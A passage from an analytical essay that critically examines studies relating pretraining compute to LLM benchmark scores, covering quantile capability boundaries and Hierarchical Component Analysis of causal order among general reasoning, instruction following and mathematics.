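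The same choices could bias an estimate of compute's effect on fine-tuned models' scores. If people with good mathematical training data prefer larger base models, high-compute models will score higher partly because of that data.

Jin and colleagues' fit does not establish their claim that pretraining compute predominantly determines general capability. They did find some support for part of it when they fine-tuned models on BBH itself and scores on that test improved only marginally. This result suggests that general capability is hard to raise by fine-tuning, at least with the method they used. It doesn't show whether base models differ because of compute, training data or something else that developers with large budgets do well.

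### Estimating the best scores at each level of compute

Fine-tuned models with the same base-model compute vary widely in their scores, and some score lower than the base model they started from. A developer deciding how much compute to buy may care more about the better models than about the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a capability boundary, a score that 98% of post-trained models at a given base-model compute should not exceed.

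The paper uses a high quantile rather than the maximum because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models people have tried, even if the models haven't improved, and because it depends entirely on outliers. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scores 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH, while the next best descendants of that base model reach 0.36 and 0.08.

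The boundary is an S-shaped function of z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), with β ≥ 0

To fit it, Zhang and colleagues minimise the following loss, summed over models, plus a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable:

ℓ(u) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)u

Here u is the model's score minus the boundary, τ is 0.98 and κ is 50. When κ is very large, this becomes the ordinary pinball loss, which adds 0.98 for each unit a model lies above the boundary and 0.02 for each unit it lies below. Raising the boundary slightly reduces the loss by 0.98 per unit for each model above it and increases the loss by 0.02 per unit for each model below it. These changes balance when 2% of models are above the boundary.

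With κ at 50, smoothing the loss shifts the fitted boundary slightly. The balance now requires the average of σ(κu) to equal 0.02, and a model 2 points below the boundary counts as 0.27 in that average, roughly a quarter as much as a model well above it. This pushes the boundary up. A reanalysis of the released data, *Executive summary*, reproduced the published values almost exactly and found that 99.4% of models lay at or below the fitted boundary. In practice, the curve is closer to a smoothed maximum than a true 98th-percentile curve would be.

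At 10²⁴ FLOPs, somewhat more than Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B used, the estimated boundary in raw accuracy is:

| IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 | MuSR | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues describe such values as what a developer can expect to reach with high probability. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, since only about 2% of models trained with that much compute should score higher. If a new model were a random draw from the same population, a developer would need about 35 independent attempts for an even chance of beating a true 98th percentile. *Executive summary* also fitted the median instead of the 98th percentile, and the values at 10²⁴ FLOPs changed by 19 points on average and by 33 points in mathematics. A competent developer should do better than the median, but the data do not show by how much.

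The few distinct levels of compute behind these curves are also unevenly represented. In the data up to June 2024, only ten base models had at least ten descendants. Llama-3-8B had 167 and Mistral-7B had 132, together more than two thirds of the 436 models in those ten groups. Qwen2-72B had only 12. The 98th percentile of 12 scores is essentially the highest score, so it protects least against outliers for the large models that determine the high-compute end of the curve.

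### Later models and the moving boundary in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves on later models. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next. Averaged over the benchmarks and periods, the S-shaped boundary had a pinball loss of 0.00493 on the later models, about a fifth lower than the 0.00623 for a flat line that ignores compute. The error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 percentage points, against 3.6 for the flat line. Knowing the compute therefore helps modestly in predicting the upper end of the scores.

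For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test can't detect a boundary that is too high, because the share can't exceed 100%. Even a boundary at a perfect score would be within 2 points. The test does show that these boundaries did not rise much. According to *Executive summary*, only about 0.6% of later models exceeded them.

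On MATH and IFEval, about 4.5% did. In the reanalysis, randomly shuffling the models among the periods reduced the difference between these two benchmarks and the other four from 3.9 percentage points to 0.9, so most of the difference seems to depend on time. The change was most persistent in mathematics.

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. To follow the boundary further, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on about 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, none of which had been on the leaderboard. This collection, Proteus-2k, includes newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. The part covering base models absent from the leaderboard has 565 entries on Hugging Face. On most tasks, the best new scores were still below the old boundaries, but the mathematics boundary had moved up, mainly at high compute.

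So the association between compute and the best mathematics scores became steeper. Post-training methods may have improved, with larger base models benefiting more. Newer base models, especially the large ones, may also have seen more mathematical text. Leaked test questions could also explain the change, although Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination when they compared scores on a later mathematics competition, AIME 2025. We can't tell from the boundary alone which of these explanations is right, and they have different implications for the effect of extra compute.

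### Size and time

To separate model size from time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a second model to the leaderboard and the newer evaluations together. It predicts the 98th percentile q from x, the logarithm of the parameter count, and from the release date t:

log(q / (1 − q)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

The function φ is a smooth time trend, and g switches from 0 to 1 in the late period. The effect of size is β early on and β + θ later. The results for one mathematical and one mostly knowledge-based benchmark are:

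| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size slope, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Size slope, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, latest date | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro still depends on scale, while small models can nearly reach the top in mathematics. Yet the late slope for size is larger in mathematics. The explanation is that the slope is in log-odds, and a change in log-odds moves accuracy less when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. The gain in accuracy for a small change in x is

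q(1 − q) × slope

which is about 0.04 for MATH and 0.12 for MMLU-Pro. If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling a 13-billion-parameter model raises the predicted boundary from 94% to about 96% on MATH and from 52% to about 60% on MMLU-Pro. In points, size matters more for MMLU-Pro. But the same doubling removes about 40% of the remaining errors in mathematics and only about 17% of those on MMLU-Pro. Which subject gains more from size depends on whether one counts points or errors.

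The 0.94 and the boundary of 0.54 at 10²⁴ FLOPs describe different dates, so they don't contradict each other. The 0.54 comes from a single curve fitted to leaderboard models from all four periods, while the 0.94 is a prediction for the latest date in a dataset that includes 2026 releases. Compute doesn't explain the difference, because a 13-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ FLOPs after about 12.8 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama-3-8B was trained on. Anyone who used the lower figure to plan a training run in 2026 would have expected far too low a score. The higher figure is less certain than it looks because it lies at the end of a fitted time trend.

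Time appears to matter far more than size here, but part of its estimated effect is really due to compute. Going from 0.03 to 0.94 is a change of 6.2 in log-odds, and at the late slope, a network would have to be several thousand times larger to achieve this through size alone. Like Kearns's model, the equation contains no token count, and newer models of a given size have often been trained on several times as much text. The time trend therefore includes the benefits of longer training, better data and better post-training.

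High scores can also hide an effect of compute. On the leaderboard's first version, which included the school arithmetic test GSM8K, the boundary eventually stopped rising with compute on every benchmark except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues think these benchmarks were too old or badly contaminated. They also looked at public results for frontier models with known compute, many of them closed. Scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME competition. MATH may have become too easy for those models. That explanation fits the mock AIME result less well, and differences in post-training could be large enough to obscure the effect of compute.

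### Only the first component rises with compute

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to principal components of the leaderboard scores. The first three components explain about 95% of the variance. The boundary for the first rises clearly with compute, while the boundaries for the second and third are almost flat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress from compute is concentrated along one dominant dimension. If the first component measures general capability, compute would be associated with mathematics mainly through what mathematics shares with the other benchmarks.

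This fits the earlier finding by Ruan and colleagues that the first component follows compute most closely within families. But the method makes a flat result easier to get. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, while the fit requires β ≥ 0, so the boundary can only rise or stay level. A component that fell steeply with compute would appear flat, but would rise if multiplied by −1. Unless the boundary was flat for both signs, the result does not rule out specialised capabilities that change with compute.

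The components also differ by base model. Jin and colleagues compared groups of models with different combinations of size and training tokens, and found that small models trained on a lot of text had an unusual pattern of scores. When they looked at individual base models, they traced this pattern to which ones happened to be in each group. A component calculated from the whole leaderboard mixes such patterns, so it may not correspond to one capability that more compute could improve.

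### Why a boundary is not a treatment effect

The effect of compute, as defined earlier, is the difference in results when the same recipe is used at two levels of compute. Moving along a capability boundary means comparing the top of one group of models with the top of another, possibly built by different developers. Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim that compute is the only driver of capability, and they treat it as a practical coordinate for planning. But their guiding question is what a developer can achieve with a given budget, and the answer depends on what would happen if that developer changed the budget.

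A high quantile can be even more sensitive to confounding than an average. Suppose compute has no effect on scores, and models score 50 if they were trained on maths-rich data and 20 otherwise. Suppose also that 1% of low-compute models and 5% of high-compute models were trained on maths-rich data. The average rises by only 1.2 points, from 20.3 for low-compute models to 21.5 for high-compute models. But the 98th percentile rises from 20 to 50, because more than 2% of the high-compute models were trained on maths-rich data.

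The boundary can also understate the effect of compute. When small models train on text generated by larger models, the boundary rises at low compute and the curve flattens, because 6ND leaves out the larger models' compute. The horizontal axis also omits compute used for reinforcement learning, which matters for mathematics because post-training changes those scores so much.

One could define a causal version of the boundary as the difference between the 98th percentile of scores if every recipe received the larger amount of compute and the 98th percentile if every recipe received the smaller amount. The observed boundaries equal these two percentiles only if developers with different budgets had comparable recipes, which is the exchangeability assumption again. Even then, the difference would describe the population and not any one developer, since the recipe that does best with little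 compute may not do best with a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also report that base models with more compute often score below base models with less, while the best post-trained scores rise much more consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the model's score before post-training. This is plausible, because a base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail to give the answer in the required form. But some of the contrast arises because each base model contributes one score, while the boundary summarises many post-training attempts and is fitted with a curve that cannot fall as compute increases. The base models differ in data as well as compute.

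## Inferring a causal order among capabilities from fine-tuned models

Comparing models fine-tuned from the same base model avoids confounding by pretraining data and architecture, but it can't show what more compute would do. It might show whether better general reasoning leads to better mathematics. If better reasoning does have this effect, compute could improve mathematics by improving general reasoning.

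Jin and colleagues developed Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), a method for inferring a few latent capabilities and a causal order among them from the scores of fine-tuned models, grouped by base model.

### Matching models to base models

The Open LLM Leaderboard's base-model column usually lists a model that is itself fine-tuned, so Jin and colleagues wrote a program to trace each entry further back. If the entry's name contains something like "Llama-3.1-8B", the program identifies the base model from that. If the name includes only a family and version, the program uses the parameter count to find the size. If the name has no useful information, it uses the architecture and parameter count.

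This last step is riskier for Llama than for other families, because many developers use Llama's architecture with their own weights. The program accepts a model as a descendant of Llama-3-8B only if it has between 7.8 and 8.3 billion parameters. Its rules for Mistral and Qwen are looser. It leaves doubtful cases unmatched, which is why only 3,360 of the 4,576 entries are matched to a base model. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, so parameter counts can't separate them, and some descendants of one may be in the other's group.

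### How base models differ

On the whole leaderboard, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance in the six scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Both analyses pool models of many sizes, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is a proxy for size.

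Jin and colleagues also ran the analysis on the descendants of one base model at a time. Size hardly varies within these groups, yet the first component still accounts for 63% (Qwen2.5-14B) to 91% (Gemma-2-9B) of the variance, so size can't fully explain why one component dominates. This doesn't show that the component is a general capability, because a bad fine-tuning run can lower every score at once, which would also make the scores move together.

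Next, they compared the three-component spaces of the eight most common base models, using a cosine distance that is 0 when two spaces coincide. Five models are within 0.03 of each other: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are close to each other but at least 0.23 from those five, and Qwen2.5-0.5B is at least 0.28 from every other model. The models don't group by developer, since Qwen2.5-7B is much closer to Llama-3-8B than to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

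The larger distances may exaggerate the differences. If the measure averages over three directions, two spaces that share two directions but whose third directions are orthogonal will be about 0.33 apart. For Gemma-2-9B, two components explain 97% of the variance, so its third direction could be mostly noise.

A test on missing scores gives better evidence for analyzing each base model's descendants separately. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three benchmarks for the descendants of Qwen2.5-14B, then filled them in using either those descendants alone or the whole leaderboard. Using the descendants alone gave a lower average error for 19 of the 20 possible choices of benchmarks. When only BBH, GPQA and MuSR were complete, it reduced the error from 20.8 points to 14.2. Adding the other models made the predictions worse, presumably because scores on different benchmarks are related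 differently among the descendants of other base models.

### What the method assumes

HCA needs some common structure, or the groups would have nothing to say about each other. The first hypothesis is that six benchmark scores x are a fixed linear mixture of three latent capabilities z:

x ≈ Gz

The mixing matrix G must be the same for every base model, so Jin and colleagues considered only the five with similar component spaces. For example, one unit of mathematical capability must add the same number of points on MATH whether a model was fine-tuned from Llama or Qwen.

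The second hypothesis is that, within each base model, the capabilities follow a linear causal model. Measured as deviations from the group's average, they are

z₁ = s₁ε₁

z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + s₂ε₂

z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + s₃ε₃

The weights w give the effect of one capability on another. The sources ε stand for whatever else changes each capability, and s sets the strength of their effects. Both w and s may differ between base models, but the causal order must be the same. Jin and colleagues interpret fine-tuning as an intervention on the sources. For example, instruction data might act mainly on ε₂ and change z₃ only through z₂.

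An exact model requires the three sources to be independent. This is a strong assumption, because a skilled team might improve both its instruction data and its mathematical data. Instruction following and mathematics would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Holding the base model fixed removes confounders from pretraining, but not this one. Jin and colleagues therefore allow "inexact" models, whose sources overlap slightly, and measure the overlap.

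### How the algorithm finds an order

Suppose H is the matrix that turns scores back into capabilities, so that z = Hx. Rearranging the causal equations for base model k gives

ε = Bₖz = BₖHx

Bₖ is lower triangular, so the formula for each source involves only its own capability and earlier ones. The aim is to find one H shared by all the base models and a separate Bₖ for each model.

The algorithm first runs independent component analysis (ICA) on the scores of each base model's descendants. ICA finds weighted sums of the scores that are as close to independent as possible, a stricter condition than the zero correlation between principal components. For base model k, it produces a matrix Mₖ, each row of which contains the weights for one sum. If the causal model is right, Mₖ = BₖH, except that ICA returns the rows in an arbitrary order.

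To find the right order, the algorithm tries every possibility. With three capabilities there are six orders for each base model, and with four base models 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For each combination it goes through these steps:

1. Take each row of Mₖ in turn and remove the part that lies along earlier rows.
2. Stack the remainders from the different base models and find the single direction that fits them best. This direction becomes the corresponding row of H.
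3. Given H, choose the lower-triangular Bₖ that brings BₖH closest to Mₖ.
4. Calculate how far the sources in this reconstruction are from the independent sources that ICA found.

Under the correct order, removing earlier rows leaves remainders that lie along the same line across base models, and the search uses this property.

For the last step, write each reconstructed source as a weighted sum of ICA's sources, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If Jᵢⱼ is the weight of ICA's source j in reconstructed source i, the inexactness for one base model is

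(1/3) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

This is the average share of squared weight that falls on the wrong sources. The overall score is the largest value among the base models, and the algorithm keeps the combination with the smallest overall score.

### An example with two capabilities

In a hypothetical example with two benchmark scores, x₁ and x₂, general reasoning is z₁ = x₁ and mathematics is z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the rows of H are h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0.6, 0.8). One unit of general reasoning adds 0.5 units to mathematics among the descendants of base model A and 2 units among the descendants of base model B.

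For base model A, the source of mathematics is ε₂ = z₂ − 0.5z₁, which gives the row h₂ − 0.5h₁ = (0.1, 0.8). For base model B, the corresponding row is h₂ − 2h₁ = (−1.4, 0.8). The row for general reasoning is (1, 0) in both models. ICA would return these rows but would not determine which capability each row belongs to.

| Order tried | Row | Base model A | Base model B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
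| General reasoning first | First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| General reasoning first | Second, after removal | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0° |
| Mathematics first | First | (0.1, 0.8) | (−1.4, 0.8) | 67° |
| Mathematics first | Second, after removal | (0.98, −0.12) | (0.25, 0.43) | 67° |

Only the correct order leaves collinear rows. Using different orders for A and B also fails, because (1, 0) isn't collinear with either mathematics row.

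The direction recovered for mathematics, however, is (0, 1) and not h₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part along h₁ has also removed some of what made h₂ the right definition of mathematics. The algorithm has recovered

ẑ₂ = 1.25z₂ − 0.75z₁

which is a mixture of mathematics and general reasoning. Nothing in the scores can undo this, because a model with ẑ₂ in place of z₂ and suitably changed weights fits them equally well.

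The mixture affects the causal conclusions. With ẑ₂ as the second capability, the effect of general reasoning becomes −0.125 in base model A, where the true effect is positive, and 1.75 in base model B. Jin and colleagues call the ambiguity benign, which is true for the causal order but not for the size or sign of an effect.

HCA can identify the causal order in this example only because the effect varies between base models. If the effect had been 0.5 in both, their rows would have been identical, and both orders would have left collinear rows.

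### What the theorem guarantees

The method belongs to causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them from observed data. Its theoretical basis is *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023), which uses "environment" to mean any setting with the same causal graph but different weights. Here, each base model is an environment. Jin and colleagues prove that HCA recovers each capability up to a linear mixture with those earlier in the causal order, provided there are at least as many base models as capabilities.

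The theorem requires the linear model to hold exactly and ICA to make no errors, which in practice means unlimited data. The sources must not be normally distributed. If you rotate independent normal variables of equal variance, the results are also independent, so ICA can't distinguish the right sums from the rotated ones. No two sources can have the same distribution.

The causal weights must also vary enough between base models. If a capability has one cause, the weight of that cause must differ between at least two base models. If it has two causes, each base model has a pair of weights, and these pairs, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line.

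The four base models in the main analysis may not show whether general reasoning improves mathematics directly or only through instruction following, even though four seem sufficient for three capabilities. Two are Llama models and two are Qwen2.5 models, and the estimated weights for mathematics fall into two close pairs, one for each family. If each pair is treated as a single point, the weights lie on a line, because any two points do. The order can then still be identified, but one can redefine the capabilities, using only the permitted mixtures, so that the direct arrow from general reasoning to mathematics disappears.

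Jin and Syrgkanis prove that even a better algorithm generally couldn't avoid the mixtures with data of this kind. For a model that meets their conditions, they construct an equally good alternative in which a capability is mixed with some of its causes. Which causes can be mixed in depends on the graph, and the worst case is a graph with every possible arrow. A "hard" intervention, which sets one capability regardless of its causes, would help to distinguish the alternatives. For mathematics, this would mean fine-tuning that made a model's mathematical ability independent of its general reasoning, which is hard to imagine anyone achieving.

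Their algorithm, LiNGCReL, recovered the correct graph in about 80% of simulations with limited data, even though the simulated data followed the model exactly. LiNGCReL also requires every source to have the same distribution in all environments. Chen, Liu and Wang (2025) object in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* that data from different laboratories can easily have different kinds of noise. The objection applies to the leaderboard too, because people who fine-tune Qwen may have different habits from people who fine-tune Llama. HCA avoids this requirement by trying every order, which is practical only because there are few capabilities.

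### The recovered order

Jin and colleagues ran HCA on subsets of the five similar base models. The subset without Qwen2-7B (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) had the best score, 0.04. HCA recovered a causal order from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics.

These names are interpretations. After the search, Jin and colleagues used the freedom to mix each factor with earlier ones to align it as closely as possible with a single benchmark. The general factor follows BBH and MMLU-Pro, with an R² of 0.96 for each. The next follows IFEval with an R² of about 0.9, and the last is almost identical to MATH Level 5. The aligned factors give the benchmarks these weights:

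| Factor | IFEval | BBH | MATH Level 5 | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Instruction following | 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.77 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| Mathematics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The "instruction following" factor depends heavily on the MATH score. By these weights, fine-tuning that added 10 points on MATH and changed no other score would raise the factor by 7.7 points. An arrow from this factor to mathematics is therefore not the same as an effect of following instructions on mathematical ability.

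The factors also match the format of the tests. The general factor draws mainly on the four multiple-choice benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro), while the other two draw mainly on MATH and IFEval, which test written responses. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists answer options for BBH, GPQA and MuSR, and its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* classes MATH and IFEval as generative evaluations. In MATH, the model's answer must match the correct one exactly. "Choosing among options" and "producing an answer in the required form" would describe the first two factors about as well as "general reasoning" and "instruction following" do.

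Jin and colleagues reasonably find the order intuitive, since solving a mathematics problem on the leaderboard requires understanding the language and giving the answer in the right format. But when they applied HCA to three mathematics subjects within MMLU, using three older base models, it placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which they call counterintuitive. The inexactness score for this result was 0.02, better than the score for the main analysis, so a low score evidently doesn't guarantee a believable order.

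The score of 0.04 is also less impressive than it looks. Because it averages squared weights, two reconstructed sources can have a correlation of nearly 0.5 and still produce a score that low. In the group descended from Llama-3-8B, which has an inexactness of 0.033, the published variances and covariance imply a correlation of 0.39 between the sources of instruction following and mathematics, compared with zero in an exact model. Teams that improve their instruction data and mathematical data together would produce such a correlation.

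The score is also not an independent test of the hypotheses, because the search kept the best of 1,296 combinations and Jin and colleagues chose the four base models because they gave the lowest score. That selection would improve the score somewhat even if the matrices shared no causal structure, and the paper gives no reference value for unrelated matrices. Jin and colleagues limit their causal claims to these four base models. The regression that links the general factor to BBH fails for descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its R² is −0.2.

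### An arrow between every pair

HCA assumes that every capability affects all the later ones, and it searches for the best full ordering without testing whether any particular arrow is needed. If two capabilities were unrelated in every base model, both orders would leave collinear rows, as in the example with equal effects, and the algorithm would still return one of the orders. The recovered order therefore can't show that two capabilities are causally unrelated, and the arrows in the published graph aren't separate findings.

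Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm, LiNGCReL, can find missing arrows. It takes a capability's rows from all the environments and counts how many independent directions they span. It then removes the rows of earlier capabilities one at a time, and each time the count falls by one, it has found a direct cause. With real scores, noise keeps the count from falling cleanly, so someone has to set a threshold below which a direction counts as zero. In the simulations, the results were quite sensitive to that threshold. Jin and colleagues left the search for missing arrows out of HCA for simplicity and because their model was inexact anyway. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also starts with a full ordering but then removes the arrows that the data don't support.

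Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive, since general reasoning and instruction following might be correlated without either causing the other, while both affect mathematics. The model also rules out feedback, so if practice in mathematics improved general reasoning and vice versa, no causal order of the three capabilities would be right.

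## Whether compute improves mathematics through general capability

If general reasoning comes before mathematics in the causal order, more pretraining could improve mathematics even if developers don't target it. Jin and colleagues use roughly this reasoning to advise developers. They say that developers with enough budget can concentrate on scaling up pretraining compute, which correlates with the general factor, and that gains in this factor will carry over to more specialised abilities. Developers with a small budget or a small model may need instruction tuning instead.

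The cascade argument works if all of the following are true:

- More base-model compute raises general capability.
- Higher general capability raises instruction following and mathematics.
- It also does so when the gain in general capability comes from pretraining and not from fine-tuning.
- Compute has no other effect on mathematics that cancels the gain.

In a linear model, the effect of log compute on mathematics is

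aT + d, with T = w₁₃ + w₁₂w₂₃

Here a is the effect of log compute on general capability, and T is the total effect of general capability on mathematics. T is the sum of the direct effect (w₁₃) and the effect through instruction following (w₁₂ times w₂₃). The last term, d, is the effect of compute on mathematics through all routes that bypass general capability. HCA, the method that produced the causal order, estimates only T.

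### Compute drops out of the within-base analysis

All descendants of one base model share its compute, so any effect of compute would shift the average of the whole group. Because HCA uses deviations from that average, its estimate of T would be the same whether compute had raised the averages a lot or not at all.

Comparing the averages of the four groups wouldn't help much either. There are only four of them, and all the base models except Qwen2.5-14B used nearly the same compute.

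The argument therefore estimates *a* by comparing base models and *T* by comparing descendants of the same base model. Suppose a laboratory doubles a training run by adding novels and encyclopedias, and the base model gains 8 points in general capability but none in mathematics. Among its descendants, mathematics scores might still be 0.8 points higher for each additional point of general capability. Multiplying 8 by 0.8 would give a predicted gain of 6.4 points in mathematics, when the actual gain was zero.

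### The link from compute to general capability

Jin and colleagues base this link on the S-shaped curve they fitted to BBH scores and log compute. They also show that models fine-tuned from stronger base models tend to do better on all six benchmarks. A cascade would produce this pattern, but so would compute, or a better training recipe, that raised each capability separately.

There are clear exceptions to the link between compute and general capability. By Jin and colleagues' token counts, Gemma-2-9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens using about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 40% less compute than Llama-3-8B, yet it scores 7 points higher on BBH.

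It is also unclear whether general capability is a single thing that compute can raise. Kearns divides BBH into three main factors, which all rise with parameter count but at different model sizes. The first to rise covers tasks such as counting objects and parsing dates, the second covers deduction and recognising sarcasm, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, covers tasks that involve keeping track of several steps. If mathematics depends mainly on the third factor, a gain in average BBH score could have very different consequences for mathematics in small and large models. The factor labels are tentative because Kearns chose them after looking at which tasks belong to each factor.

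### What the published weights add up to

Jin and colleagues publish a causal graph for each base model. The total effects below follow from their weights:

| Base model | General → instructions | General → mathematics | Instructions → mathematics | Total effect T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
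| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

For Llama-3-8B, the calculation is 0.06 + 2.76 × 0.27 ≈ 0.81. The mathematics factor is almost identical to the MATH score, so one more unit of general capability adds about 0.8 points on MATH. An increase of one standard deviation in the general factor, about 5.7 units among these models, would add 4.6 points. The published graphs have no error bars.

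HCA identifies each factor only up to a mixture with earlier ones, so the negative weights for the Qwen models don't mean that better reasoning harms mathematics. If we add c times the general factor to the instruction-following factor, w₁₂ becomes w₁₂ + c and w₁₃ becomes w₁₃ − cw₂₃. The two changes cancel in T, so the total effect is better determined than its split into direct and indirect effects.

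But the total, T, is also a less impressive finding than it looks in the graphs. When the general factor comes first and the sources are independent, T is the slope from regressing mathematics on general capability among the descendants of one base model. A positive T means descendants with better general scores tend to have better mathematics scores. That would also happen if mathematics improved reasoning, or if careful teams improved both and careless teams damaged both.

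### The weights under other choices of data

Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. In one check they removed "badly" fine-tuned models, meaning those whose average score was below that of their base model. In another they kept all the models and added the descendants of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The total effects change a great deal:

| Base model | Main analysis | Badly tuned models removed | Six base models |
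|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | – | −0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 0.10 |

The middle column assumes that the labels in that graph are in the same order as in the main one. If so, the weight from instruction following to mathematics is negative for both Llama models, at −0.36 and −0.33. If the last two labels are swapped, the weight is negative for Qwen2.5-14B instead.

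Jin and colleagues say the overall pattern is the same after the removal. That seems true of the factors' rough meaning and order, but not of the effects. They acknowledge that the causal model fits less well. The worst inexactness score rises from 0.04 to 0.13, and GPQA and MuSR, which the model explains poorly, get more weight in the general factor.

The fall in T could mean that the bad fine-tuning runs had produced most of the association between reasoning and mathematics. The filter itself could also have lowered T. It selects models by their average score, so a descendant with weak reasoning stays in the data only if its mathematics or instruction following makes up for it. This makes reasoning and mathematics look less positively related than they are. A filter that used only information available before the evaluation, such as the training method, would avoid this bias.

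The totals in the last column are negative because HCA produces a different first factor with six base models. This factor rises with BBH and MMLU-Pro but falls with IFEval and MATH, so raising it trades lower scores on the second pair for higher scores on the first. Its negative effect on mathematics is therefore not evidence that general reasoning is harmful.

Still, the change of factor is a problem for the cascade argument, because the factor that compute is supposed to raise appears or disappears depending on whether two small groups of models are in the data. Jin and colleagues explain that ICA, the first step of HCA, finds two candidates for the first factor among the descendants of the base models they analysed. One is close to general reasoning and the other is the trade-off. The two fit about equally well, and they say it is hard to argue for either. They suspect the small samples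 are the cause, since the added groups have only 65 and 94 models while the other four have more than 150 each.

In their blog post, Jin and colleagues describe the arrow from general capability to instruction following as sensitive and the arrow from instruction following to mathematics as more robust. The estimate for the second arrow is positive for all six base models, ranging from 0.12 to 0.57, and is larger for Qwen than for Llama, as in the main analysis. The check without badly tuned models fits their description less well. Even if the second arrow is robust, it supports the advice about compute only if compute also raises instruction following.

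Data from the first version of the leaderboard better support a link from general reasoning to mathematics. That version had different benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues used descendants of five base models: Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. In these data, the factor closest to ARC, a set of school science questions, comes before the one closest to GSM8K. The weight between them is positive for every base model, from 0.42 for Llama-2-13B to 2.34 for Llama-3-8B, and the inexactness scores are low.

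However, a factor close to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating common misconceptions, has replaced general reasoning at the start of the order. Few people would conclude that developers should work on truthfulness to improve reasoning. If we don't believe the arrow from truthfulness to reasoning, we need an independent reason to believe the next one.

The factors also fit some base models outside the analysis poorly. Jin and colleagues took the regressions that relate each factor to its closest benchmark and applied them to other base models:

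| Base model | R² for general capability and BBH | R² for instruction following and IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.20 | −1.18 |

A negative R² means the regression predicts worse than the group's average would. The fit is worst for the two smallest models, which matters because any argument about scaling up compute depends on connecting small models with large ones.

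Nobody seems to have published a replication of the order. The closest thing to an outside test is of LiNGCReL, the algorithm from which HCA developed, so it doesn't directly test HCA or the leaderboard result. Chen and colleagues applied LiNGCReL to a language model's internal representations of stories, where the background should affect the condition and both should affect the ending. Their own algorithm recovered these relations more accurately than LiNGCReL did, though they say a broader evaluation is needed.

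### An experiment on instruction following

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned four base models on the instructions in IFEval, about 500 examples. IFEval has no reference answers, so they had GPT-4 write them. If instruction following improves mathematics, MATH scores should rise as well.

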